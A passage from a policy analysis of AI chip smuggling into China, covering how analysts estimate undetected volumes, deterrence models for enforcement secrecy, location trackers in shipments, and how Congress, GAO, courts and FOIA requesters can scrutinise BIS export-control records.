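To estimate what nobody has found, analysts divide the volume detected by the share of smuggling they think gets detected:

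*total = detected ÷ detection rate*

Suppose investigators and reporters have found 20,000 smuggled chips. The total number smuggled is 100,000 if they found 20 percent of them, and 400,000 if they found 5 percent.

The count of 20,000 chips does not help determine which rate is right. Miscounting the chips by a tenth changes the estimated total by a tenth, but the choice of rate can quadruple it. The total is most sensitive to the rate when the rate is low. Lowering the rate from 20 to 15 percent adds about 33,000 chips, while lowering it from 10 to 5 percent adds 200,000.

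Epoch assumes that authorities detect around 25 percent of chip smuggling, based partly on research showing that they detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The Earthmade case fits that argument, since one indictment covers two years of alleged sales. But the comparison with tax evasion is shaky, because tax authorities can audit people at random to learn how much evasion their ordinary work misses, while BIS has published no random sample of exported chips.

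Epoch is not sure of the rate either. Its main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

Using one rate for every kind of scheme is another problem. A $2.5 billion scheme involves many more people, payments and warehouses than the sale of a few dozen chips, so investigators are probably more likely to find it. If they find half of the volume in very large schemes and a tenth of the rest, Epoch's 282,000 documented H100e imply about 800,000 in total. A single rate of 25 percent implies 1.13 million. (Both figures assume that every allegation is true.)

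The rate also depends on when the analyst estimates it, because cases surface late. By 2028 the public will probably know about more of the smuggling of 2025 than it does today. An analyst who has already allowed for undetected schemes should therefore not simply add Earthmade's chips to an old total, because that total may already include them.

### Carrying the uncertainty through a simulation

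Nobody knows the rate, so the main estimates use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analyst chose, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The analyst then reports the middle result and the range containing 90 percent of the results.

In the example of 20,000 detected chips, suppose the computer picks detection rates evenly between 5 and 20 percent. The middle result is 160,000 chips, and 90 percent of the results fall between about 104,000 and 348,000. If the analyst instead thinks a rate between 5 and 10 percent is as likely as one between 10 and 20, the middle result can rise to 200,000, even though the evidence about chips hasn't changed. Simulation shows how much the assumptions matter, but it can't supply the missing rate.

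Epoch runs two models. The diversion model starts with the twelve cases and discounts the doubtful ones. Epoch counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then assumes reports are about 80 percent accurate and divides by the detection rate. A single calculation using the middle value of each range gives about 620,000 H100e. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

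The other model estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. About 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a log scale, would have sold 120,000. Epoch then adds an allowance for chips that do not pass through these sellers. Through 2025, this model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

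Epoch combines the two models by averaging random results from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 and the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of this range is higher than the bottom of either model's range. That makes sense if the models' errors are unrelated, because a result that is too low in one will often be offset by the other. But both models use several of the same cases and the same journalists' reports. If those reports are exaggerated, both models' estimates will be too high, so the low end deserves more weight than Epoch's combined range gives it.

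### Comparing sales with data-centre capacity

Another method doesn't need a detection rate. An analyst starts with the number of chips a company bought, then subtracts those found in its data centres and those whose absence has a lawful explanation.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia missed. Epoch lacks the evidence to rule these explanations out, so its model lets the number that went to China range from none of the 50,000 to all of them.

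Prosecutors in the Supermicro case make a similar argument, alleging that the Southeast Asian buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Their argument is stronger because they also have messages about where in China to send the servers.

The method works badly for whole countries. In a note on AI infrastructure, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known capacity of Chinese data centres as a lower bound because many sites are undisclosed. Subtracting a lower bound from estimated supply does not isolate smuggled chips. Looking for the chips missing from the rest of the world does not help either. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing power by about 1 million H100e, which is more than its central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China.

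ChinaTalk checked an estimate of China's chip supply against an estimate of its demand. One author added up the supply while another estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement lends some support to the total but does little to confirm the smuggled part. The supply estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so smuggling could be half or double its middle estimate and the two totals would still roughly agree.

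### Trade statistics and resale prices

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries' customs services should record it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of the two sets of records, published on 17 September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

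The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Someone breaking American rules has a reason to misdescribe a server when it leaves Malaysia, but less reason to do so when it arrives in China, where reselling restricted chips is not illegal. Epoch calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Customs records often disagree about lawful goods too, because the two countries may classify a product differently, or one may record where a server was made while the other records where it was sent next. A useful test would be whether Malaysian and Chinese records disagree as much about computers that the controls don't cover.

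Rising trade on one route is even weaker evidence of how many chips get past the controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the value a year earlier. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers had a reason to stock up before the Diffusion Rule's deadline in May.

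Company sales by country can also mislead. About 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but only 1 to 2 percent came from shipments there, according to Fortune (2025). A multinational can pay through its Singapore office for chips that go straight to a data centre in another country, so the difference does not measure smuggling. The fraud charges Singapore brought against three men over server sales worth about $390 million are much better evidence of smuggling than the billing figures.

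Prices are some evidence of how hard chips are to get, because buyers should pay a large premium if enforcement makes chips very scarce. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more in China than lawful ones did in the United States, and that buyers waited only weeks. Some buyers did pay a large premium. In Epoch's list, one broker's order cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, but another went from $180 million to only $230 million.

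Price alone isn't enough to work out how many chips were sold, because it rises both when fewer chips get in and when more companies want them.

CNAS also searched three Chinese websites for controlled chips and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who disclosed their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling cards had about 400. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives almost 100,000 chips for sale in December 2024. This assumes that the sellers who disclosed their stock were typical and that no two sellers were advertising the same chips. CNAS warned that some listings were probably fake, and used the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

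### How much the main estimates agree

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024 and 2025, through Malaysia only | More than $3 billion | Not given |
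| Financial Times, July 2025 | April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion | Not given |
| The Information, 2024 | Up to mid-2024, eight networks | More than $100 million each | Not given |

The last row comes from *Written Testimony*, in which Allen told a House committee that reporters had seen evidence of completed deals from each network.

The number of chips a dollar figure represents depends on whose price it reflects. The Financial Times' $1 billion is what buyers in China paid, and Epoch converts it to about 24,000 chips. At the manufacturer's price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 32,000.

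CNAS's estimate also shows how quickly informed opinion changed. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. It gave a 50 percent chance that they would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024 if someone made a concerted effort. CNAS's later median estimate for 2024 was eleven times that threshold. Smuggling probably grew faster than CNAS expected, but the later estimate also drew on much richer press reports.

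The three simulations are closely related, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025, from a similar model. Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers and thanks researchers from both earlier projects for their comments. All three depend on a handful of investigations by the same newspapers, and the two later ones use the Supermicro indictment. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when that case became public.

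ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100 in its total. Epoch thinks many of them were older A100s and converts CNAS's estimate to about 103,000 H100e. With that conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Epoch gets a higher total partly because it assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells.

The customs comparison is the most independent evidence because it doesn't rely on brokers' accounts or assumptions about detection. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, around 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. Some smuggled chips also took other routes, so a total in the low thousands is very hard to believe, but the comparison is compatible with both 300,000 and 1 million.

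## When secrecy helps enforcement and when it hurts

BIS could narrow these estimates by publishing how many shipments it stops, how many buyers it visits and how often a visit finds chips missing. The usual objection is that smugglers would also see the figures. Whether the figures would help them depends on what keeps them from shipping.

### The odds that stop a smuggler

Suppose a smuggler gains *g* if a shipment gets through and loses *L* if the authorities catch it. If he thinks they will catch it with probability *p*, he expects to make (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. That is a loss whenever

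*p > g ÷ (g + L)*

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 10, the threshold is one in six.

The *p* in this condition is the smuggler's estimate of his chance of being caught, which may differ from the real chance. BIS can therefore deter him by catching more shipments, which it can do openly, or by letting him overestimate how many it catches, which requires secrecy.

Real thresholds vary a lot. In Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, one order cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, while another cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. If a smuggler who gets caught loses the chips and pays a fine of twice their cost, the threshold is 26 percent for the first order and 8 percent for the second. For a smuggler in China who loses only the chips, the thresholds rise to 51 and 22 percent. Prison raises the loss for anyone American agents can reach. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according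 to a U.S. Department of Justice release about two people charged in California in August 2025.

At Epoch's assumed detection rate of 25 percent, the second order would not have been worth the risk either way, yet someone placed it. The buyer may have thought the risk was lower, or may not have weighed the risk this way.

### How a bluff wears off

A smuggler revises his estimate of the chance of being caught as he watches what happens to other people's shipments. Suppose he starts with a Beta(1,4) belief, which means he reasons as if he had seen five shipments and the authorities had caught one. Each new shipment he sees adds one to either the number caught or the number that got through.

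| What he has seen | His belief | Expected chance of detection | Does he ship, if the threshold is one in six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Beta(1,4) | 1 in 5 | No |
| One shipment gets through | Beta(1,5) | 1 in 6 | Indifferent |
| Two get through | Beta(1,6) | 1 in 7 | Yes |
| Two get through, then an arrest | Beta(2,6) | 1 in 4 | No |

After the arrest, the smuggler is unwilling to ship again until five more shipments get through. So an agency that actually catches one shipment in five has little to fear from smugglers who keep count, because they will usually see enough arrests to be deterred. An agency that catches far fewer relies on smugglers overestimating the risk, and each shipment that gets through lowers their estimate.

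Research on young offenders supports the direction of this effect. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) found that an arrest raised an offender's estimate of the chance of getting caught by 6.3 percent, compared with getting away with the crime. *On Deterrence* (Schubert and Mulvey) reports that offenders lower their estimates when a crime goes undetected. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found that high-risk youth in Denver updated their estimates in a similar way.

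In the example, the smuggler's estimate of the detection rate is one in three if the first shipment is caught and one in six if it gets through. The measured effect of an arrest is much smaller, probably because real offenders hold firmer beliefs. A smuggler with a Beta(10,40) belief also expects detection one time in five, but he would need to see eleven shipments get through before he shipped. This fits Anwar and Loughran's finding that experienced offenders respond less to an arrest. However, chip brokers have more money at stake and better lawyers than the teenagers in that study.

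Delays in making cases public also slow the fall in a smuggler's estimate of the risk of detection. Chip cases often become public about two years after the conduct, so a shipment that seems to have succeeded may already be under investigation. If the smuggler with the Beta(1,4) belief thinks that half of all detections are still hidden from him, two quiet shipments lower his estimate only to about 17 percent, just above the threshold. A third lowers it to 16 percent, and he ships. By keeping investigations secret, BIS therefore prolongs deterrence, but in this example by only one shipment.

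A separate argument for secrecy is that people dislike not knowing the odds, even when the average risk stays the same. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car speeding on a highway and asked how likely a ticket was and how sure they were of that estimate. In general, drivers who were less sure were less willing to speed, but this effect was weaker when they thought a ticket was more likely. A driver who expects a ticket can take uncertainty to mean they might not get one. Barnum and Nagin cite a laboratory study of tax evasion that found the same pattern. Vagueness improved compliance when the chance of getting caught was around 10 percent and worsened it at around 90 percent. Another study they cite found that ambiguity had no deterrent effect.

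In *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a 2015 Justice Department bulletin, Loughran, Brame and colleagues suggest that the authorities might deliberately create ambiguity about detection. If chip smugglers think their risk of being caught is low, as the size of the trade suggests, some vagueness may well help BIS. It will not help for long if smugglers can judge the risk from their own experience.

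### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

Game theorists have found that an inspector often does better by publishing part of the plan. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a simple game in which one player gets a payoff of 1 if both players move at the same time, and 2 if she first commits to a fixed move that the other player sees. She can get almost 2.5 if she commits to a random mix of moves and shows him the odds but hides the outcome of each draw.

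The mathematician Michael Maschler applied this idea to inspections in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends his work. The inspector openly commits to a "roulette wheel" that determines whether to inspect each time, and the other side cannot see the result before choosing whether to cheat.

The smuggler with the one-in-six threshold illustrates why this helps. Suppose checking a lawful shipment costs the agency 1, a smuggled shipment it catches costs it 3, and one it misses costs it 12. If the agency cannot bind itself, then in equilibrium it checks one shipment in six and the smuggler cheats one time in ten. If he never cheated, the agency would save money by not checking, and he would start cheating again. The agency's average cost is 1.2 per shipment. If it can bind itself to checking slightly more than one in six, cheating is no longer worthwhile and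 the average cost falls to about 0.17, with almost the same number of checks.

The agency has to keep the draw itself hidden. If the smuggler knew which shipments it would check, he would use the other five out of six. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about computer security: randomising helps the defender only if the attacker has to respond to the odds instead of the current draw.

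Security agencies have used this approach. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes one system that places police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and another that assigns air marshals to flights. Both randomize their schedules on the assumption that attackers will learn the odds by watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the best schedule against an attacker who knows the odds is also a best response to one who does not, so the defender need not worry about which kind of attacker it faces.

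The result may not carry over fully to chips. It can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as a smuggling ring can by using several routes. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that committing first never leaves the leader worse off in a two-player game, but most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players. BIS faces many smugglers, and foreign governments that decide whether to let its officers in.

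BIS would also have to make smugglers believe the announced odds. Conitzer points out that stating a policy is not enough if whoever states it would gain by breaking it afterwards. An agency that announced checks on one buyer in six would be tempted to save money by checking fewer. Publishing the number of visits each year would make the announced odds easier to believe, so in this respect secrecy about totals weakens deterrence.

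The number of officers also limits what an agency can promise. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the smuggler can count them. If the inspector has one visit to make in twelve months, and the gains and losses are the same as before, the best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of one in 17 and raise that probability slowly in later months. The smuggler complies until the visit happens. But about 65 percent of the time, it happens with at least a month left, and he then ships with no risk of inspection. BIS should therefore hide how many visits it has left and publish the total only after the year ends.

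When resources are very thin, announcing where the inspectors are can make sense. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that if there are few police, announcing their positions at least stops speeding on those roads, while if there are many, or fines are high, secrecy makes people obey everywhere. Suppose there are ten equally busy smuggling routes and BIS can check a tenth of the shipments on each. This deters nobody, because it is below the threshold of one in six. If BIS announced that it would concentrate on five routes, it could check a fifth of the shipments on each and stop the smuggling there. With twice the resources, it could check a fifth of the shipments on all ten and would have no reason to name any.

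However, smugglers can change routes. If BIS announced that it was watching Malaysia, they could go through Thailand. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with police in India to study how drunk drivers learn where checkpoints are. Drivers who know where a fixed checkpoint is can avoid it, and smugglers choosing between ports probably have more time to plan than drunk drivers do. For chips, BIS would do better to publish the overall odds of being caught without revealing which places it is watching.

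In the model of Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020), some offenders are naive and misjudge how much effort the authorities put into enforcement. The outcome is either strong enforcement that these offenders underestimate or weak enforcement that they overestimate. An agency that people underestimate has good reason to correct them, so a sophisticated smuggler could take BIS's silence as a sign that its enforcement is weak.

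### Trackers hidden in server shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the trackers were used only in selected shipments under investigation and could help build cases against people who profit from smuggling. BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security investigators and the FBI may take part. The method is decades old, and agents have also used it on aircraft parts.

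A tracker can show that a server left Malaysia for China, which the exporter's paperwork would not, but only if the smuggler does not remove it. Secrecy helps here because the smuggler must not know which shipments carry a tracker or where it is hidden.

The general method of tracking shipments may no longer have been a secret. Five other people in the server trade told Reuters they knew about the trackers, and another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro servers. One shipment in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. A reseller who found the large ones might have stopped looking. The Reuters report may have taken that advantage away from investigators by telling readers about the smaller devices.

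The Reuters story probably hurt enforcement most against careless smugglers, who had not known to look for trackers. But smugglers who read it also had to search every server or accept a higher risk of getting caught. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities used trackers or when they began, so smugglers learned that a server might contain one but not how likely that was.

There is no good evidence that the exposure deterred anyone. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors, and TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* notes that the indictment mentions an audit in August 2025, the same month as the Reuters story. Even if the audit came after the story, one scheme already under way would be weak evidence about people still deciding whether to start. The $300 million Earthmade case is not evidence either way, because the alleged conduct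 ended in 2024. An analyst would need to compare smuggling attempts before and after August 2025, but smugglers who gave up leave no record.

Secrecy about targets has a better record. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement then disrupted two more attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. If the defendants had known agents were watching them, they could have dropped the plan or changed the route.

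The government can disclose the legal basis for trackers without helping smugglers much. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* explains that agents need either a warrant or the company's consent, but a smuggler who knows this still does not know which server to check for a tracker. Lawful manufacturers and their customers have an interest in knowing the legal limits. Nvidia responded to the story by denying that it installs secret tracking devices in its products, presumably because a rumour that it did could reduce its sales.

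Some members of Congress prefer a method that needs no secrecy. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking on powerful chips. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) describes a similar plan in the House. If every chip had to report its location, smugglers would know about the check but would have to defeat it each time.

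### What secrecy costs lawful companies

The deterrence condition also applies to honest companies. Suppose an exporter can make a $30 million profit on a $100 million sale but is not sure whether an unpublished reading of the rules forbids it. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million. If the exporter expects BIS to find any violation and impose the maximum, the sale loses money on average once the chance that it is illegal exceeds 13 percent, so the company would turn down a sale that was 85 percent likely to be lawful.

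A smuggler already knows that his sale is illegal, so vague rules don't deter him. Hiding the rules, unlike hiding the inspections, therefore mainly deters law-abiding exporters, whom BIS has the least reason to deter. The sales they give up are hard to measure because companies seldom announce that they have declined an order.

BIS might sometimes want this extra caution. Its officials' broad spoken warnings about Huawei's Ascend chips probably led some companies to avoid lawful work involving the chips, and an official might count that as a success. But companies that didn't hear the warnings could still do that work, and so could foreign competitors outside BIS's reach.

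Letters to single companies produce the same inequality. They also do not reliably keep their contents from China, since Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients the unpublished limits in April 2025. Licence conditions have the same weakness, because a Chinese buyer that might want to get around them gets a copy of any that bind it.

Some companies cannot follow a rule because they learn what it means too late. In November 2026, for example, BIS stated that its 2023 requirement had always covered data centres mainly serving remote Chinese users. Apart from the democratic objection to secret law, this is poor enforcement because a company cannot change how it screened a customer two years ago.

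Secrecy also deprives BIS of help from exporters. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, proposes that intelligence agencies declassify edited findings, such as how front companies tend to name themselves, known diversion hubs and suspicious buying patterns. Exporters could then turn away a buyer before any chips left. Smugglers would read the same list and choose different names, so the advice would need regular updates. But warnings about a smuggler's warehouse, bank or purchasing history should stay useful for longer, because these are harder to replace than a name.

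Chung, a former intelligence officer, also acknowledges that companies may tell BIS less if they suspect that spy agencies will use their proprietary information. He suggests keeping companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work and having independent reviewers check that they stay separate. That would require BIS to say publicly how it uses such reports.

### Products designed to fall just below the line

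The best argument for withholding standards is that companies design products around them, as Nvidia did with the H20. Lazear compares enforcement with school exams. He thinks teachers should tell weak students what will be on the test, so that they learn at least that much, but keep it vague for strong students, who will then study everything. Nvidia is like the strong students, so this reasoning supports withholding the standards from it.

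A limit would be hard to keep secret, though. Chip companies have to find out whether they need a licence, and each answer from BIS narrows the range in which the limit could lie. If a designer knew that a limit on memory bandwidth was somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, and BIS would rule on any design, ten well-chosen questions would locate it to within about 4 gigabytes per second. BIS could refuse to answer hypothetical questions, but companies would then spend years developing chips without knowing whether they could sell them.

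BIS can also respond to chips designed around a rule while keeping the rule public. It can publish several limits at once, so that a designer who cuts one kind of performance cannot make up for it with another. It can also keep its public power to require a licence when a chip below the limits is likely to go to a forbidden use. It used that power on the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. This gives designers a reason to consult BIS early or stay well below the limits. They are deterred by knowing that BIS may step in, and publishing its letter to the company afterwards would not weaken that deterrent.

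Designing a chip to fall below a limit is lawful, but misreporting its performance is not, and audits can deter misreporting. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who manipulate their results under a published classification rule. Audits deter them once the expected penalty passes a threshold, provided that the auditor makes a commitment to audit that they can observe. BIS could apply this to the laboratory tests it requires for chips like the H200 by announcing what share of certificates it will recheck but not which batches.

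### Which details merit secrecy

For each enforcement detail, BIS could ask how a smuggler would use it to avoid detection, how a lawful company would use it to comply, and how long the answers will remain true.

| Detail | Use to a smuggler | Use to a lawful company | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments and buyers under investigation | Changes route or destroys evidence | Stops dealing with the buyer | Withhold until the case ends, with private warnings where safe |
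| Informants and intelligence methods | Cuts off the source | Very little | Withhold |
| Dates of visits, and how many remain | Stages equipment or waits | Has its paperwork ready | Withhold until afterwards |
| Technical limits and official readings of the rules | Buys or designs below the line | Knows what it may sell | Publish |
| Yearly totals of visits and failed checks | Estimates the average risk | Sees which regions need more care | Publish after a delay, in large groups |
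| Legal grounds for a restriction | Almost none before an arrest | Can judge its scope or appeal | Publish |

Draft rules need secrecy for a short time, because buyers stockpile when they hear that a new rule is coming. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the rule takes effect.

The totals are the hardest to judge. If BIS visits very few buyers, publishing the number could encourage would-be smugglers who had assumed enforcement was stricter. The most experienced smugglers would learn the least from it because they can already judge from their own shipments. No one could calculate the actual chance of getting caught from the number of visits alone, because that also requires knowing how many illegal shipments got through, which even BIS does not know.

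## Who can check: Congress, courts, auditors and requesters

Because BIS chooses which enforcement figures to publish, it can hide poor results, so someone outside the agency must be able to check its records. Congressional committees, GAO auditors, judges and people who file records requests can each obtain some of what BIS withholds. The committees and auditors can see the most but can publish little of it.

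### What Congress can see and publish

Under ECRA's confidentiality clause, a committee's chair or senior minority member can demand licensing records. Only the full committee can publish them, and it must first find that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The minority party can therefore read the records but needs votes from the majority to release them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power to publish in November 2026, when it released the records of the H200 approvals.

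Congress has the right to ask for information, but it has not always received quick answers. In a House debate printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Congress could find licensing data difficult to get. His committee had worked throughout the previous Congress to establish that BIS was routinely approving licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC. Members also may not know that BIS has sent a particular company a letter, and so may not know to ask for it.

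Mast was supporting a bill requiring BIS to report regularly without a request. President Trump signed it on 19 August 2025 as Public Law 119-34. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Secretary of Commerce to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each licence application, the report must give the applicant, the item and its classification, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the submission date. It must also give the date, place and result of end-use checks, and aggregate statistics on the applications. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) points out that Congress could already have requested all of this.

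The law covers only buyers in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on one of two BIS blacklists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. That covers Huawei and SMIC, whose licences had prompted the debate, but it leaves out several kinds of AI chip buyer. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is not one of the two, so an application to sell H200s to Tencent or Alibaba would appear in the report only if BIS had blacklisted the buyer separately. The law also excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because of its location, and a newly formed front company in Beijing, because it is not yet on either list. The same limit applies to end-use checks, so BIS need not report a visit that finds chips missing from a data centre in Singapore.

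Everything except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and Congress did not require anyone to publish those statistics. BIS must also leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation.

BIS owed the first report by 19 August 2026, and it is not clear whether the committees received it. The records that the House committee released in November do not show whether it arrived, because BIS had compiled them in May. Either committee could confirm that it received the report without revealing its contents. The duty to report also depends on funding. In the House debate, Representative Johnny Olszewski said that the administration had frozen 10 percent of BIS's budget, and that BIS was handling over 40,000 applications a year on a computer system it had not updated for more than 15 years.

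Congress cannot stop a shipment just by reading the licence. Akin Gump notes that the reports could be the basis for hearings, questions to companies, new bills or requests that BIS revoke licences. BIS can refuse such a request, and Congress would then have to pass a law to overrule it.

### What GAO's auditors found

GAO spent 16 months on *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of BIS requested by Senator Charles Schumer. The audit reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, while the branch responsible for licensing went from 217 to 218. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that deals with foreign threats to American communications technology. The number of applications the licensing branch processed each year rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. That works out at about 114 applications per position at the start and 174 at the end,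 although some of these staff write rules instead of reviewing applications.

Enforcement roughly kept pace, with positions growing by 44 percent and end-use checks by 46 percent, to 1,509 in 2023. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product worldwide, and GAO did not report how many involved AI chips or how many buyers failed.

BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. It told the auditors it had used a staffing model for a 2024 assessment, but did not give them the model. So even an auditor with access to confidential files may not get the analysis behind an agency's claim.

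GAO's findings on information sharing also affect how outsiders should read licensing records. BIS writes reports on how trustworthy foreign buyers are and keeps them on a classified site that only a few people at the Defense and Energy departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know such a report exists. Officials have sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. If the departments' recommendations on the H200 licences ever become public, some recommendations to deny may have been made to get information from BIS rather than to oppose the sale.

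The Defense Department identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed in the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing so for five. It said the conditions on three of them repeated promises the exporter had already made, and the conditions on the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS may well have been right about all five, but Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones. The public has no chance of noticing such a removal if even the department that negotiated the condition can miss it.

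GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, better access to information, consultation before BIS changes a condition, and clear written guidance on conditions. Commerce accepted all four, but GAO cannot make it carry them out.

### What a judge can review

ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) covers judicial review as well as rulemaking. A company that thinks BIS has treated it unlawfully therefore cannot bring the usual lawsuit, in which a judge examines whether the agency followed the required steps, explained its decision and had evidence for it.

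*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2022, shows how little judicial review remains. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not let BIS list anyone over human rights. Because it could not sue under the APA, it had to argue that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Such a claim can succeed only if Congress has not expressly ruled out all review, no other procedure is available, and the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The court thought the company was unlikely to win because ECRA lets BIS pursue foreign-policy goals, which can include human rights, so the company stayed on the list.

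Courts can also still hear constitutional claims, such as a claim that BIS denied a company due process. A company that BIS wants to fine can contest the case before an administrative law judge. Neither route helps much with an unpublished order that the recipient obeys.

The Commerce letter to Anthropic shows the exemption's effect. A judge in an ordinary APA case could have asked why Commerce had departed from BIS's published view that remote use of software is not an export, whereas a judge in an *ultra vires* case could decide that Commerce had misread its own rules and still leave the letter in force. A plaintiff would have a better argument under the ECRA provision on emerging technologies that Commerce cited in the letter. GAO describes that provision as requiring a regular interagency process and a public comment period, which the plaintiff could call a specific and mandatory duty.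 Commerce would answer that the same provision mentions interim controls, and that the letter also rested on § 744.22(b). No judge considered the point, because Legion dropped its suit when access returned.

Secrecy also limits who can sue. The company that receives a letter knows its contents but may not want to sue the agency that decides its other licence applications. Its customers and competitors may have more reason to sue, but they seldom have the text.

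### Requests for records

Congress exempted BIS from every part of the APA except the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). If a requester sues over a refusal, the agency must show the court that one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. BIS usually relies on Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects from disclosure.

Two decisions under the Export Administration Act, ECRA's predecessor, show why judges have accepted this. In 1985 Richard Lessner asked Commerce for the names of American companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. Commerce refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987). The court found that Congress had meant the act's confidentiality clause to work with Exemption 3, that the clause left officials only limited discretion, and that it protected a narrow class of information.

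Lessner also argued that the clause protected licence applications, not licences Commerce had granted. The Ninth Circuit answered that successful applicants are still applicants, and that members of Congress had used the two terms interchangeably. It thought Congress was mainly worried that competitors could combine a company's name with published details of a sale to work out its commercial position. Another FOIA exemption already protects trade secrets, but a judge has to apply it record by record, and the court concluded that Congress had wanted a simple rule instead.

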